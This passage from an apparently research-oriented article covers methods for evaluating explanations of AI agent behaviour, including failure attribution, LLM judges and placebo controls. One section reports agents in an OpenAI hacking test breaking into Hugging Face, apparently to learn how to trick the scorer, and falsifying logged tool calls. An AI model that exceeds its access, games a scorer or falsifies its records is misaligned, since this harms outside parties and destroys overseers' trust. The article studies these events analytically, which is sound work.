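| Books | yes | no | Self grounded |
| Books | no | yes | Externally grounded |
| Keeps looking for the date | no | no | Genuine gap |
| Books | no | no | Ungrounded |
| Keeps looking for the date | yes | no | Missed internal evidence |
| Keeps looking for the date | no | yes | Missed external evidence |
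| Keeps looking for the date | yes | yes | Missed recognition |

In the first four rows the agent's behaviour agrees with the evidence, and the last four are mismatches.

If the agent had written "the date is 14 May" without looking, the method would label the booking self-grounded and report no mismatch, so anyone auditing purchases should probably treat self-grounded requirements as unchecked. The method also has no label for contrary evidence. It would leave the date open whether the results page showed 15 May or no date at all, although ignoring a wrong date is a different mistake from never seeing one. It also assigns "missed external evidence" when an agent opens another page to double-check a date it has already seen, even though the agent may only be careful.

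### How well the explanations matched the logs

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 runs in which agents answered questions. Some questions came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that requires tools such as web search, and others came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. One agent, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools, while another repeatedly plans, acts and reflects. A third agent's runs came from a public collection and consist mostly of its reasoning.

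In one baseline, a language model filled in the whole report in a single attempt, and the explanation was based on that report. In the other, the model explained the raw log directly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the explanations. The full method produced a usable explanation for all 548 runs, but the direct explainer produced none for 99 of them, even with 20 attempts at each. Some of the logs were too long for it.

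To score the reports, human annotators built their own versions for 32 runs, working from the logs. The score is the share of entries in the human version that the generated report matched:

score = matched requirements, added up over all steps ÷ requirements in the human report, added up over all steps

The full method averaged 0.82 and the single-attempt reports averaged 0.06. An entry got no credit if even one detail was wrong, such as a citation, so a score of 0.06 doesn't mean that 94% of the report was false. The full method did worse on the third agent's runs, averaging 0.64.

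People and a model judge then rated the explanations. The table shows the share of favourable ratings, where "faithful" includes explanations only partly faithful to the log.

| Rating | Full method (32 runs) | Single-attempt report (31) | Direct from the log (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the log, human | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Exhaustive, human | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| Exhaustive, model | 94% | 71% | 100% |
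| Good overall, human | 97% | 55% | 22% |
| Good overall, model | 91% | 68% | 83% |

The direct explanations are what most people would get by pasting a log into a chatbot and asking what happened. More than half were unfaithful to the log, yet the model judge rated every one exhaustive and most good overall.

The judge did better when it compared explanations with the full method's report, flagging 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful to the log. Judging from the published percentages, it also flagged about 20 of the 70 that people had accepted, so this check would work as a first filter but not as a final judgment.

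All 32 runs in the human study came from just 12 questions, and none of the agents had to book or buy anything.

### True to the log and wrong about the cause

"Faithful" in these ratings means only that the explanation agrees with the log, not that it gives the agent's real reason.

Suppose the explanation of the flight booking adds that the agent skipped the date because it was concentrating on the price limit. Every event it mentions is in the log. But the agent might instead have lost track of the date because the user's request was thousands of words back, or assumed that the website would ask for a date before taking payment. These three accounts match the log equally well, and at most one gives the main reason.

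An evaluator who has a copy of the website and a saved state of the agent could remove the price limit and see whether the agent still books without checking. If no such copy is available, the evaluator can still score the account of events but should mark the reason as untested.

### Naming the agent and step that caused a failure

Engineers mostly ask why a run went wrong, and a program can score part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues studied teams of language-model agents that take turns acting. They asked an outside model to read the log of a failed run and name the agent and the step responsible, a task known as *failure attribution*.

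They call a mistake *decisive* if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned failure into success. If Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, then a mistake by agent i at step t is decisive when

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the right answer. Suppose a search agent leaves out the date at step 2 and a booking agent pays at step 5 without checking it. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure, but the label is "search agent, step 2" because that mistake came first. This rule keeps scoring simple, and it suits runs where the visible problem is only a consequence of an earlier error, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. But blaming the booking agent isn't wrong either, and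 *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a later benchmark have more than one acceptable answer.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The experts who labelled it were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before they discussed them. They worked by reading the logs, and nobody corrected the step they blamed and reran the system to see whether it would succeed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that this kind of test is necessary.

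A single corrected rerun would not be enough evidence either. Suppose the flight team succeeds in 17 of 20 reruns with the date added at step 2, and in 6 of 20 with step 2 unchanged, because the booking agent sometimes notices the missing date. The correction is then responsible for about 11 of the 17 successes.

People find longer runs harder to label. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators mark the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) was 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on programming runs averaging 120 steps. A model can't be expected to match labels that the annotators themselves disagree on.

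### How good models are at it

The table compares GPT-4o, an old model that Zhang and colleagues tested, with *FALAT* (2026), a system that searches the log by tracing dependencies between steps. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to the question the team was working on. The teams built by an algorithm had short logs, while the hand-built team had logs of up to 130 steps.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
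|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| FALAT | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |

When GPT-4o saw the whole log, it was much better at naming the agent but worse than chance at naming the step in the generated teams' logs. Without the correct answer, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried were worse than chance at naming those steps. But across all the hand-built team's failures combined, each method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive mistake, which may be enough for an engineer deciding what to fix first.

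FALAT is a big improvement, but it still identifies the wrong step in seven out of ten of the hand-built team's failures. Bigger models alone don't seem to solve this, since *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain from model size when models simply read the log and answered.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader task, finding and classifying all the errors in a log, including harmless ones. People annotated 148 long logs, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Vineis and colleagues took their third agent's runs from this collection.

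### Injected errors leave clues

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by causing the failure themselves. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators took successful runs, injected an error at one step, and kept only the runs that failed as a result.

But injecting an error can leave traces that reveal the faulty step. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays a text game. A simple classifier that scored each step on its own, without seeing the task or any other step, picked the faulty step in every run. GPT-4.1 read the whole log and was 58.8% accurate, and Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 did slightly worse. In 310 of the 311 runs, the faulty step was also the last one with any written reasoning, so a rule that picked that step, ignoring what the reasoning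 said, was 99.7% accurate.

Models trained on the benchmark's labels learned this clue. They scored at least 99.7% on the published benchmark, which would have made them look nearly perfect at explaining failures. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models not trained on the labels lost at most 9.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with failures that agents made on their own. The task is to name the first faulty turn.

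| Method | Injected errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's activations | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The one-turn classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall, but GPT-4.1 is far better on natural failures, the ones people need explained. The type of task may partly explain this, since all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural failures came from other kinds of work. Evaluations should still report results for injected and natural failures separately, as they should for agents with expected and unexpected strategies.

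The scoring rule can hide weak explanations too. On Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name every faulty agent in a conversation, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When an answer counted only if it named exactly the faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

A correct label such as "search agent, step 2" shows where the trip went wrong but not why the agent left out the date, so an evaluator has to test the stated reason separately.

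### Inferring a motive from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, hundreds of language-model agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the news site The Decoder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work.

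The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They analysed the reasons agents gave for joining in, according to a summary of the report by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three. The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. Others included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared resources.

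The circumstances fit this motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required, so stolen answers would have been of little use. They worried that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, but OpenAI's version ran no such check. An explainer that had this information, and assumed the agents had it too, would have struggled to make sense of what they did. The agents' behaviour also provided some evidence for this motive. One leading agent seemed to lose interest in the attack once others found no link between Hugging Face and the test. However, METR adds that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

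All this makes METR's account more convincing than the explanation that the agents were stealing solutions. METR still hedged with "seemed" and calls its detailed answers preliminary, for good reasons. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its reasons look better than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

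The log wasn't fully reliable either, because the agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Checking an explanation against a log assumes that the agent couldn't alter the log.

More fundamentally, the main evidence for the motive is what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasons can differ from what drives its choices. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and an OpenAI researcher suggested that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations. An agent that joined because others asked it to might still have written that learning about the scorer would be useful, so its transcript could look the same as that of an agent that joined to learn about the scorer.

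A tester could try to separate these motives by running new agents in a sealed copy of the test. The tester would tell some agents at the start that the scorer checks only the answer, and would block requests from peers for others. If telling agents about the scorer kept them from joining the attack, and blocking requests made little difference, METR's explanation would be much stronger. But METR had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

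## How human and model judges rate explanations

Evaluators often ask people or a language model to rate an explanation when they cannot rerun the agent, as was the case for most of the agents METR investigated, or when a behavioural test is too much work. They typically ask whether the explanation is clear, satisfies the reader, makes the reader trust the agent, and seems correct.

Such ratings measure plausibility. Raters who watch the delivery robot turn away from the short corridor, which has a ramp and a crowd, can say whether "it avoids people" is clearer than "it avoids ramps", but both explanations fit what they see. If most raters prefer "it avoids people", we learn what people expect of robots but not why this one turned away. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers who do consult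 people mostly collect such opinions, which don't show whether an explanation helps anyone perform a task.

It is correct to ask people directly whether an explanation is faithful, but those who can't see how the system reached its output have to guess the answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, for example, people rated on a seven-point scale whether an explanation showed them "why the system thought what it did", with instructions to ignore whether the system was right.

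### Reasons borrowed from human players

Some early work on game-playing agents shows how well an explainer can be rated without any evidence about an agent's reasons. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then jumps across a river on logs. Twelve people thought aloud while they played, which produced 225 actions paired with spoken reasons. The researchers wrote rules that generated sentences like these reasons and trained a neural network to produce a fitting one for each move.

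On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. This measures how well the network chose what a human player would have said, and neither the training nor the score used the agent's own reasons.

Fifty-three people then watched three robots fetch food in a disguised version of the game. All three made the same moves, so any difference in ratings came from what they told people. One gave the network's reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and one participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

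For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected more than 2,000 reasons from 60 players, trained a network directly on them, and had 128 people rate the results. The raters scored each reason on whether it made them confident in the character's ability, looked human-made, adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The network's reasons were rated higher than reasons picked at random from the recordings, but lower than those three researchers had chosen as the best. Random reasons are a weak baseline, as the paper acknowledges, because they may mention a car or log that isn't there.

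Human players chose the moves in this study, and the network wrote reasons for them afterwards. A high score for helping people understand "why the agent behaved as it did" therefore can't show that the network had identified an artificial agent's reasons. One participant said they judged the explanations by asking, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

In a second study, 65 people compared two versions of the network. One took as input only the seven-by-seven area around the frog, which was enough for a trained agent to play well, and the other took the whole board. The whole-board version gave 48 people more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the narrower version. Similar majorities preferred the whole-board version for explaining mistakes and surprising moves, and some people thought it gave a fuller picture of the agent's thinking. But if an agent sees only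 the nearby squares, a log at the far side of the board can't be its reason for moving, so people may prefer the less faithful explanations.

The researchers were open about most of this. The first paper states that such reasons "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", and both papers recommend adding other methods when someone needs a more accurate account. The researchers also claimed that the reasons give some insight into what the agent is doing or why. That is harder to accept, because they didn't test in either paper whether reading the reasons helped anyone predict the agent's behavior. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on this work, describes the first phase as establishing "baseline plausibility", which seems fair.

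### The explanations that helped and the ones people liked

Zhang and colleagues, who built the search-and-rescue agents, had the same 29 people both use and rate explanations. Most were university students, and nobody told the participants which strategy the agents followed.

In the prediction questions, participants watched an animation of an agent's moves, predicted the next one, read an explanation, and predicted again. In the preference questions, the animation also showed what the agent did next, and participants indicated on a five-point scale which of two explanations was more helpful. In both tasks, they also flagged anything that seemed wrong.

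A language model wrote the first set of explanations after reading the path through the decision tree, and a language model wrote the second after reading raw states and actions. A human expert wrote the third set, and a template turned the path into sentences for the fourth. The table compares the first set with each of the others. An odds ratio above 1 means better predictions with the first set, and a positive preference score, on a scale from −1 to 1, means that people liked the first set more.

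| Compared with | Odds ratio, main text | Odds ratio, appendix | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 14.15 | 18.14 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Template | 18.14 | 4.01 | 0.71 |
| No explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 | not tested |
| Human expert | no significant difference | no significant difference | −0.41 |

The main text and the appendix give the same three odds ratios but assign them to different comparisons. All three are statistically significant, so the conclusion is the same either way. Odds are the number of right predictions for each wrong one. An odds ratio of 14.15 means that someone who is right half the time with one explanation would be right about 93% of the time with the other. This estimate is imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with a true ratio from about 6 to 33.

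Path-based explanations helped people predict the agent far better than explanations from states and actions did, but people didn't significantly prefer them. Interviews suggest this was because some participants judged whether an explanation could fit some agent, rather than whether it fit this one. They recognised that an explanation from states and actions didn't match the agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could have been valid for a different policy.

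Participants clearly preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones but predicted no better with them. However, the comparison of predictions depends on only 16 cases in which a prediction was right with one explanation and wrong with the other. The published p-value implies that these cases split ten to six, and even a twelve-to-four split would not have been statistically significant. The expert's explanations may therefore have been somewhat more or somewhat less useful for prediction than the path-based ones.

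People were also poor at finding false statements. The odds ratio between a statement being false and a participant flagging it was 1.62, where 1 would mean no relation, and it wasn't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.3 to 10, so the study doesn't prove this, but it gives no reason to rely on people to find them. Participants also flagged problems in the template and expert explanations, which contained no false statements, although some may have been objecting to the logic.

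### Language models as judges

Ratings by people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges instead. With a rubric, the judge awards points for each criterion on a list. In pairwise ranking, it picks the better of two explanations. Ranking doesn't require the judge to assign scores, but it produces a winner even when both explanations are false.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) includes a rubric for scoring an explanation's faithfulness from 0 to 10. Under its instructions, faithfulness means matching the model's behaviour, not telling a persuasive story. But the judge sees only one prompt, the model's output and the explanation, and up to four of the ten points are for describing a "plausible internal reason".

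In one of the paper's examples, the prompt contained an invented fact, and the model answered "No" when asked whether Chad's capital is called Canberra. The explanation received low marks for faithfulness because it appealed to real geography instead of the invented fact. But the model would also have answered "No" if it had ignored the invented fact and relied on real geography, so the explanation might have been true.

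An explanation can sway a judge even when the judge can see the evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They then added an explanation that supported the answer and changed nothing else.

| Added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
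|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept every answer, right or wrong. To check whether they also made the judges more discerning, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

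criterion = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Higher discriminability means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower criterion means it accepts more answers, right or wrong. At the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises discriminability only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers the criterion from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues, who analysed each judge separately, also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discriminability.

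When a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, adding a plausible one led the judge to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for generic filler. Persuasive arguments, which used 41 techniques including threats, worked no better on average than plain justifications, so an explainer can mislead a judge without trying to manipulate it.

Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although Luna rejected fewer on a second dataset, as most judges did. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not for every judge.

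These judges were grading answers rather than explanations of an agent's behaviour. The result is still a reason to worry about using models to rate such explanations, because these judges could have checked the image, while a judge without access to the target agent has nothing comparable to check.

### Length, style and the judge's own writing

Judges also respond to features unrelated to truth, and these biases change from one generation of models to the next. Earlier language-model judges were known to change their verdict when two answers swapped places, but Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that judges from 2026 rarely do. They also tested eight cheaper judges that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Answer order affected all eight, and tone affected them even more. Rewriting the better answer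 in an emotional tone cut a typical judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

The effect of length depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o penalised filler but rewarded more complete responses. A test that pads only the worse answer would not detect a judge's dislike of padding, so Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one. For judges that work with images, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that length is a bigger problem than order.

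*MM-JudgeBias* also found that models tended to give their own outputs higher scores. *FaithLens* (2025), which evaluates written explanations, suggests that this preference may concern style more than content. Switching to a different judge left the helpfulness and informativeness scores stable but changed the readability scores, especially for GPT-4.1, and the paper concluded that models rate their own writing as more readable. However, *Judging the Judges* found that judges didn't consistently favor models from their own family. Using judges from several families, none of them the explainer's, is a simple precaution, although all of them can still accept a false reason if it is fluently written.

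### Giving the judge something to check against

Zhang and colleagues had programmed their agents, so they could automatically generate a correct explanation for GPT-4o to use as a reference. GPT-4o ranked three explanations, presented in random order, by how well they agreed with this reference. When GPT-4 explained the Rescue agents, GPT-4o ranked the path-based explanation first in 50 of 100 cases, the one based on states and actions in 29, and the one written without behaviour data in 21. The human participants, who had no reference and were asked about helpfulness, expressed no clear preference between the first two. GPT-4o's ranking shows only which explanation was closest to the reference, so the top-ranked one could still be wrong.

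The reference can also be a cause that the researchers planted. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into a model's written reasoning and then asked the model why its answer lacked something it would normally include. The judge read the hint and the model's reply, then classified the reply as disclosing the hint's influence, fabricating another reason or evading the question. The judge only has to compare two texts, which language models do fairly well, and doesn't have to guess what happened inside the model. This method depends on the hint having been the real cause.

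A structured log of events can help a judge spot factual errors in an explanation, but it can't confirm the agent's motive. Vineis and colleagues' model judge caught most of the explanations that misreported events once it could compare them with a checked report.

An explanation can be scored without a judge's opinion by running the target agent. In its Crafter tests, *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* based the faithfulness score on the policy's actions, so even near-perfect fluency did not raise it.

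### What ratings are good for

An explanation can be faithful and still fail because people can't follow it. Zhang and colleagues' template explanations listed the conditions on the path one after another, such as "room (3, 2) doesn't contain rubble" and "engineer is not in room (3, 2)", sometimes for dozens of lines. The lists contained no false statements, but people predicted the agent's next move much better from the language model's prose version of the same path, and strongly preferred it.

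When people make the predictions, their accuracy reflects some of the harm done by bad writing. A model predictor may read a list of 30 conditions without difficulty, so an explanation could score highly in a test that uses only models and still be useless to the engineer who asked for it. Human ratings would expose this problem. Comments are often more useful than scores because they show what a reader was missing. In the second Frogger study, many people wanted to know the agent's longer-term plan after it made a mistake, while some found it easier to work out what had gone wrong one step at a time.

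Gyevnar and Towers recommend using both ratings and measures of what people can do with an explanation, because the two complement each other. Raters are well placed to judge whether they understood the explanation, whether it answered their question and whether it was too long. A separate behavioural score is needed to measure whether the explanation is true of the agent. The ratings and the behavioural score should not be averaged, because good writing could then make up for a false reason.

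## Controls against fluent but wrong explanations, with a worked evaluation

Behavioural scores can mislead too. A predictor may forecast the delivery robot's route better after reading an explanation because the explanation gave the robot's real reason, because it contained facts about the building that would help anyone predict any robot, or because the explainer made a lucky guess from common sense. A tester can control for this with placebo explanations, much as drug trials give some patients a pill with no active ingredient.

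### Four controls

A *placebo* explanation has the same length and fluency as the real one but gives no reason. For the robot, it might read, "After weighing up the options this morning, the robot settled on the long corridor as the more suitable route." It mentions the route because the real explanation does, so the two texts differ only in the reason. If the placebo improves forecasts as much as the real explanation, the stated reason contributed nothing. Some of the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured could have come from confident wording. Placebos are hard to write because even "this morning" suggests that the robot's choice varies from day to day. It helps to use several and to check that readers find them as fluent as the real explanation.

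A *swapped-agent* control replaces the explanation with one that the same explainer wrote for a different agent that took the same action in the same situation. This catches explanations that help only because they contain information about the task, like the reasoning about a reading passage that helped predict every model's answers. It also catches an explainer that writes the same thing about every agent. The two agents must be known to have different reasons, since otherwise a true explanation of one would also be true of the other. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* includes a suitable pair of Crafter policies, which took the same action in the same state but received different explanations from the paper's method, FAX. The paper uses the pair as an illustration and doesn't report how swapping the explanations affects the scores.

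A *blind explainer* knows the situation and the action but has no other evidence about the agent, so its score measures how well an explainer can do with common sense alone. It can do very well, as GPT-4's guesses about the Rescue agents showed. If the blind explainer scores high, the test can't show whether the explainer being tested learned anything from the agent. The explanation being tested may still be true, since both explainers may have found the true reason.

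The tester then needs an agent whose behavior common sense would explain incorrectly. If none is available, the tester can alter an ordinary agent and ask for a new explanation. An explainer that relies on evidence should change its explanation, while one that relies on common sense will probably repeat its earlier one.

### Removing the most important feature

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* altered its targets in this way in a test on tables of data. The targets were three classifiers that predicted whether a patient had diabetes, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a loan applicant was a good risk. The researchers removed the feature that mattered most to each classifier (blood glucose, the number of previous crimes and the size of the loan, respectively) and retrained it on the rest. A language model is likely to cite glucose when explaining a diabetes prediction, because glucose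 is important in diabetes, but the retrained classifier can't use it.

Scoring worked as in Crafter, except that a prediction counted as correct if editing the record moved the classifier's probability in the direction the explanation implied. A random explanation would score about 0.5.

| Classifier | Unaided model, original | Unaided model, feature removed | FAX, original | FAX, feature removed |
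|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Credit | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Published average | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On the original classifiers, the unaided language model beat FAX without querying them. After the removal, FAX's average held steady and the unaided model's fell. A comparison on the original classifiers alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that testing claims was a waste of effort.

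It's unclear how far the unaided model's average score fell. The paper's tables give an average of 0.60 and its text gives 0.68, while the three scores in the table average 0.63. FAX's lead after the removal is therefore between 0.03 and 0.11. Nearly all the fall came from the reoffending classifier, where the unaided model did worse than chance. Its score rose on the diabetes classifier, perhaps because the remaining medical features worked roughly as expected. Each classifier had only 12 questions, so some of these changes may be noise.

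The unaided model's prompt also lacked the dataset description that FAX received, which makes the comparison unfair. That can't easily explain why the unaided model's score fell, though, since the description was missing both times. The scoring was lenient, because an edit that barely moved the probability earned half credit. An explainer may therefore have lost very little credit for a claim about a feature the classifier no longer used. Reversing a feature's effect would be a stricter test. If a classifier learned from data in which high glucose went with good health, an explainer relying on common sense would predict the wrong direction.

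### Two explainers and 500 mornings

A worked example shows how the controls fit together. All of its numbers are invented.

The delivery robot's standard software avoids people. The tester makes an altered version that ignores people and avoids ramps. On the original morning, when the short corridor had both a ramp and a crowd, both versions took the long corridor. The altered version is the main one to explain, because an explanation based on common sense would wrongly attribute its choice to the crowd.

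Two explainers receive the record of that morning and of 30 earlier trips by the same robot, including a few when the ramp or the crowd was missing. Explainer A writes, "Seeing how busy the short corridor was, the robot thoughtfully chose a quieter route so that it wouldn't be in anyone's way." Explainer B writes, "Ramp in the short corridor. It goes the long way whenever there's a ramp." Forty readers who know only about that morning rate A's explanation 4.6 out of 5 on average and B's 3.1.

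The tester then simulates 500 mornings, 125 for each combination of ramp and crowd, having chosen them before reading either explanation. A language model from a different developer acts as the predictor. It forecasts the robot's route on each simulated morning three times in separate sessions, once with no explanation, once with A's and once with B's. In every session it also sees the original morning, including the route the robot took.

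| Short corridor contains | Altered robot takes | Right with no explanation | Right with A's | Right with B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp and crowd | long | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Ramp only | long | 70 | 15 | 115 |
| Crowd only | short | 45 | 10 | 110 |
| Neither | short | 110 | 125 | 125 |
| All 500 mornings | | 350 (70%) | 275 (55%) | 475 (95%) |

The explanations tie on the original arrangement, where the predictor needs no help, and when the short corridor is clear. A tester who used only those two arrangements would have credited both explainers with a gain of six points, from 94% to 100%. That could easily happen with real recordings if the ramp is put out on busy days. Once the ramp and the crowd vary separately, A's explanation has a gain of −15 points and B's has a gain of 25. A's corrected 20 forecasts and made 95 correct ones wrong, while B's corrected 130 and made 5 wrong.

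The tester runs the controls on the same mornings and repeats everything with the standard robot. The table shows how often the predictor was right.

| What the predictor read | Altered robot (avoids ramps) | Standard robot (avoids people) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 74% |
| Placebo | 71% | 75% |
| A's explanation of this robot | 55% | 95% |
| A's explanation of the other robot | 55% | 95% |
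| A's explanation, written without the 30 trips | 55% | 95% |
| B's explanation of this robot | 95% | 94% |
| B's explanation of the other robot | 56% | 55% |
| B's explanation, written without the 30 trips | 56% | 94% |

A wrote the same explanation every time. It is true of the standard robot and scores 95% there, slightly better than B's, so a test on ordinary robots alone would have ranked A first. The swap reveals the problem even on the standard robot, because A's explanation of the other robot works just as well. The blind control is less informative on the standard robot because the obvious guess is correct. B scores 94% there even without the trips, so only the altered robot shows that B used them.

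The tester's final report could be quite short:

B's explanation of the altered robot raised forecast accuracy from 70% to 95%, a gain of 25 points (95% interval 21 to 29). It beat the placebo by 24 points, and beat both B's explanation of the standard robot and B's blind explanation by 39. A's explanation lowered accuracy by 15 points (interval 11 to 19), and A gave the same explanation for both versions of the robot. Readers preferred A's explanation, 4.6 to 3.1. We tested one original morning, two versions of one robot and one predictor.

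### How many test situations are enough

B's gain is so large that about 26 mornings would probably have been enough to detect it. Most real gains are smaller, and the number of test situations needed rises quickly as the gain shrinks.

For each test situation, the change from the explanation is +1 if it corrects the forecast, −1 if it spoils it and 0 otherwise. If c is the share corrected and s the share spoiled, the average change is c − s, which is the gain, and its variance is c + s − (c − s)². The number of situations needed is roughly

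n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c + s − (c − s)²] ÷ (c − s)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, so a useless explanation would appear to help or harm in 5% of evaluations. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real gain of the expected size.

Suppose an explanation corrects 10% of forecasts and spoils 5%. The tester then needs n = 7.84 × 0.1475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 460 situations. If the same five-point gain came from correcting 20% and spoiling 15%, the tester would need about 1,090. If it came from correcting 5% and spoiling none, about 150 would be enough. So a small pilot that counts corrected and spoiled forecasts is worth running first.

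These figures are for a predictor that forecasts each situation both with and without an explanation. With a separate group of situations for each condition, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 situations per group. The comparison with the placebo needs its own calculation, because an explanation may beat no explanation by ten points but the placebo by only three.

### Several tests of one explanation

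The 460 situations also have to be independent, and several tests of the same explanation usually aren't. If A is wrong about the ramp, its explanation will repeatedly make forecasts wrong on ramp-only mornings, and the tester will learn almost nothing new about A from the hundredth such morning.

Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, the factor by which the sample has to grow:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

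Here m is the number of tests per explanation, and r is the correlation between results for the same explanation (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree). With five tests per explanation and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the tester needs 1,380 tests instead of 460, spread over 276 explanations. At the same correlation, 500 tests of a single explanation give about as much information as two independent tests.

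Whether this matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. To show that B's explanation helps predict this robot, the tester should count mornings, as long as they aren't near copies of one another. Claiming that B is a good explainer requires counting explanations, preferably of different agents, and the worked example has only one or two from each explainer.

In the Crafter benchmark, the count shrinks from 615 predictions per method to 123 explanations of 41 scenarios. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* sensibly averaged the results within each scenario before comparing FAX with general reflection, which gave a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.28 for FAX's lead. Even 41 overstates the number of independent cases, because the scenarios use only three policies and 14 different game states, one of which appears in six scenarios. The lead is probably real for those policies, but three is a small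 sample for a conclusion about policies in general.

### Training explainers on the score

A score that works well as a measurement may work less well once developers train explainers to raise it.

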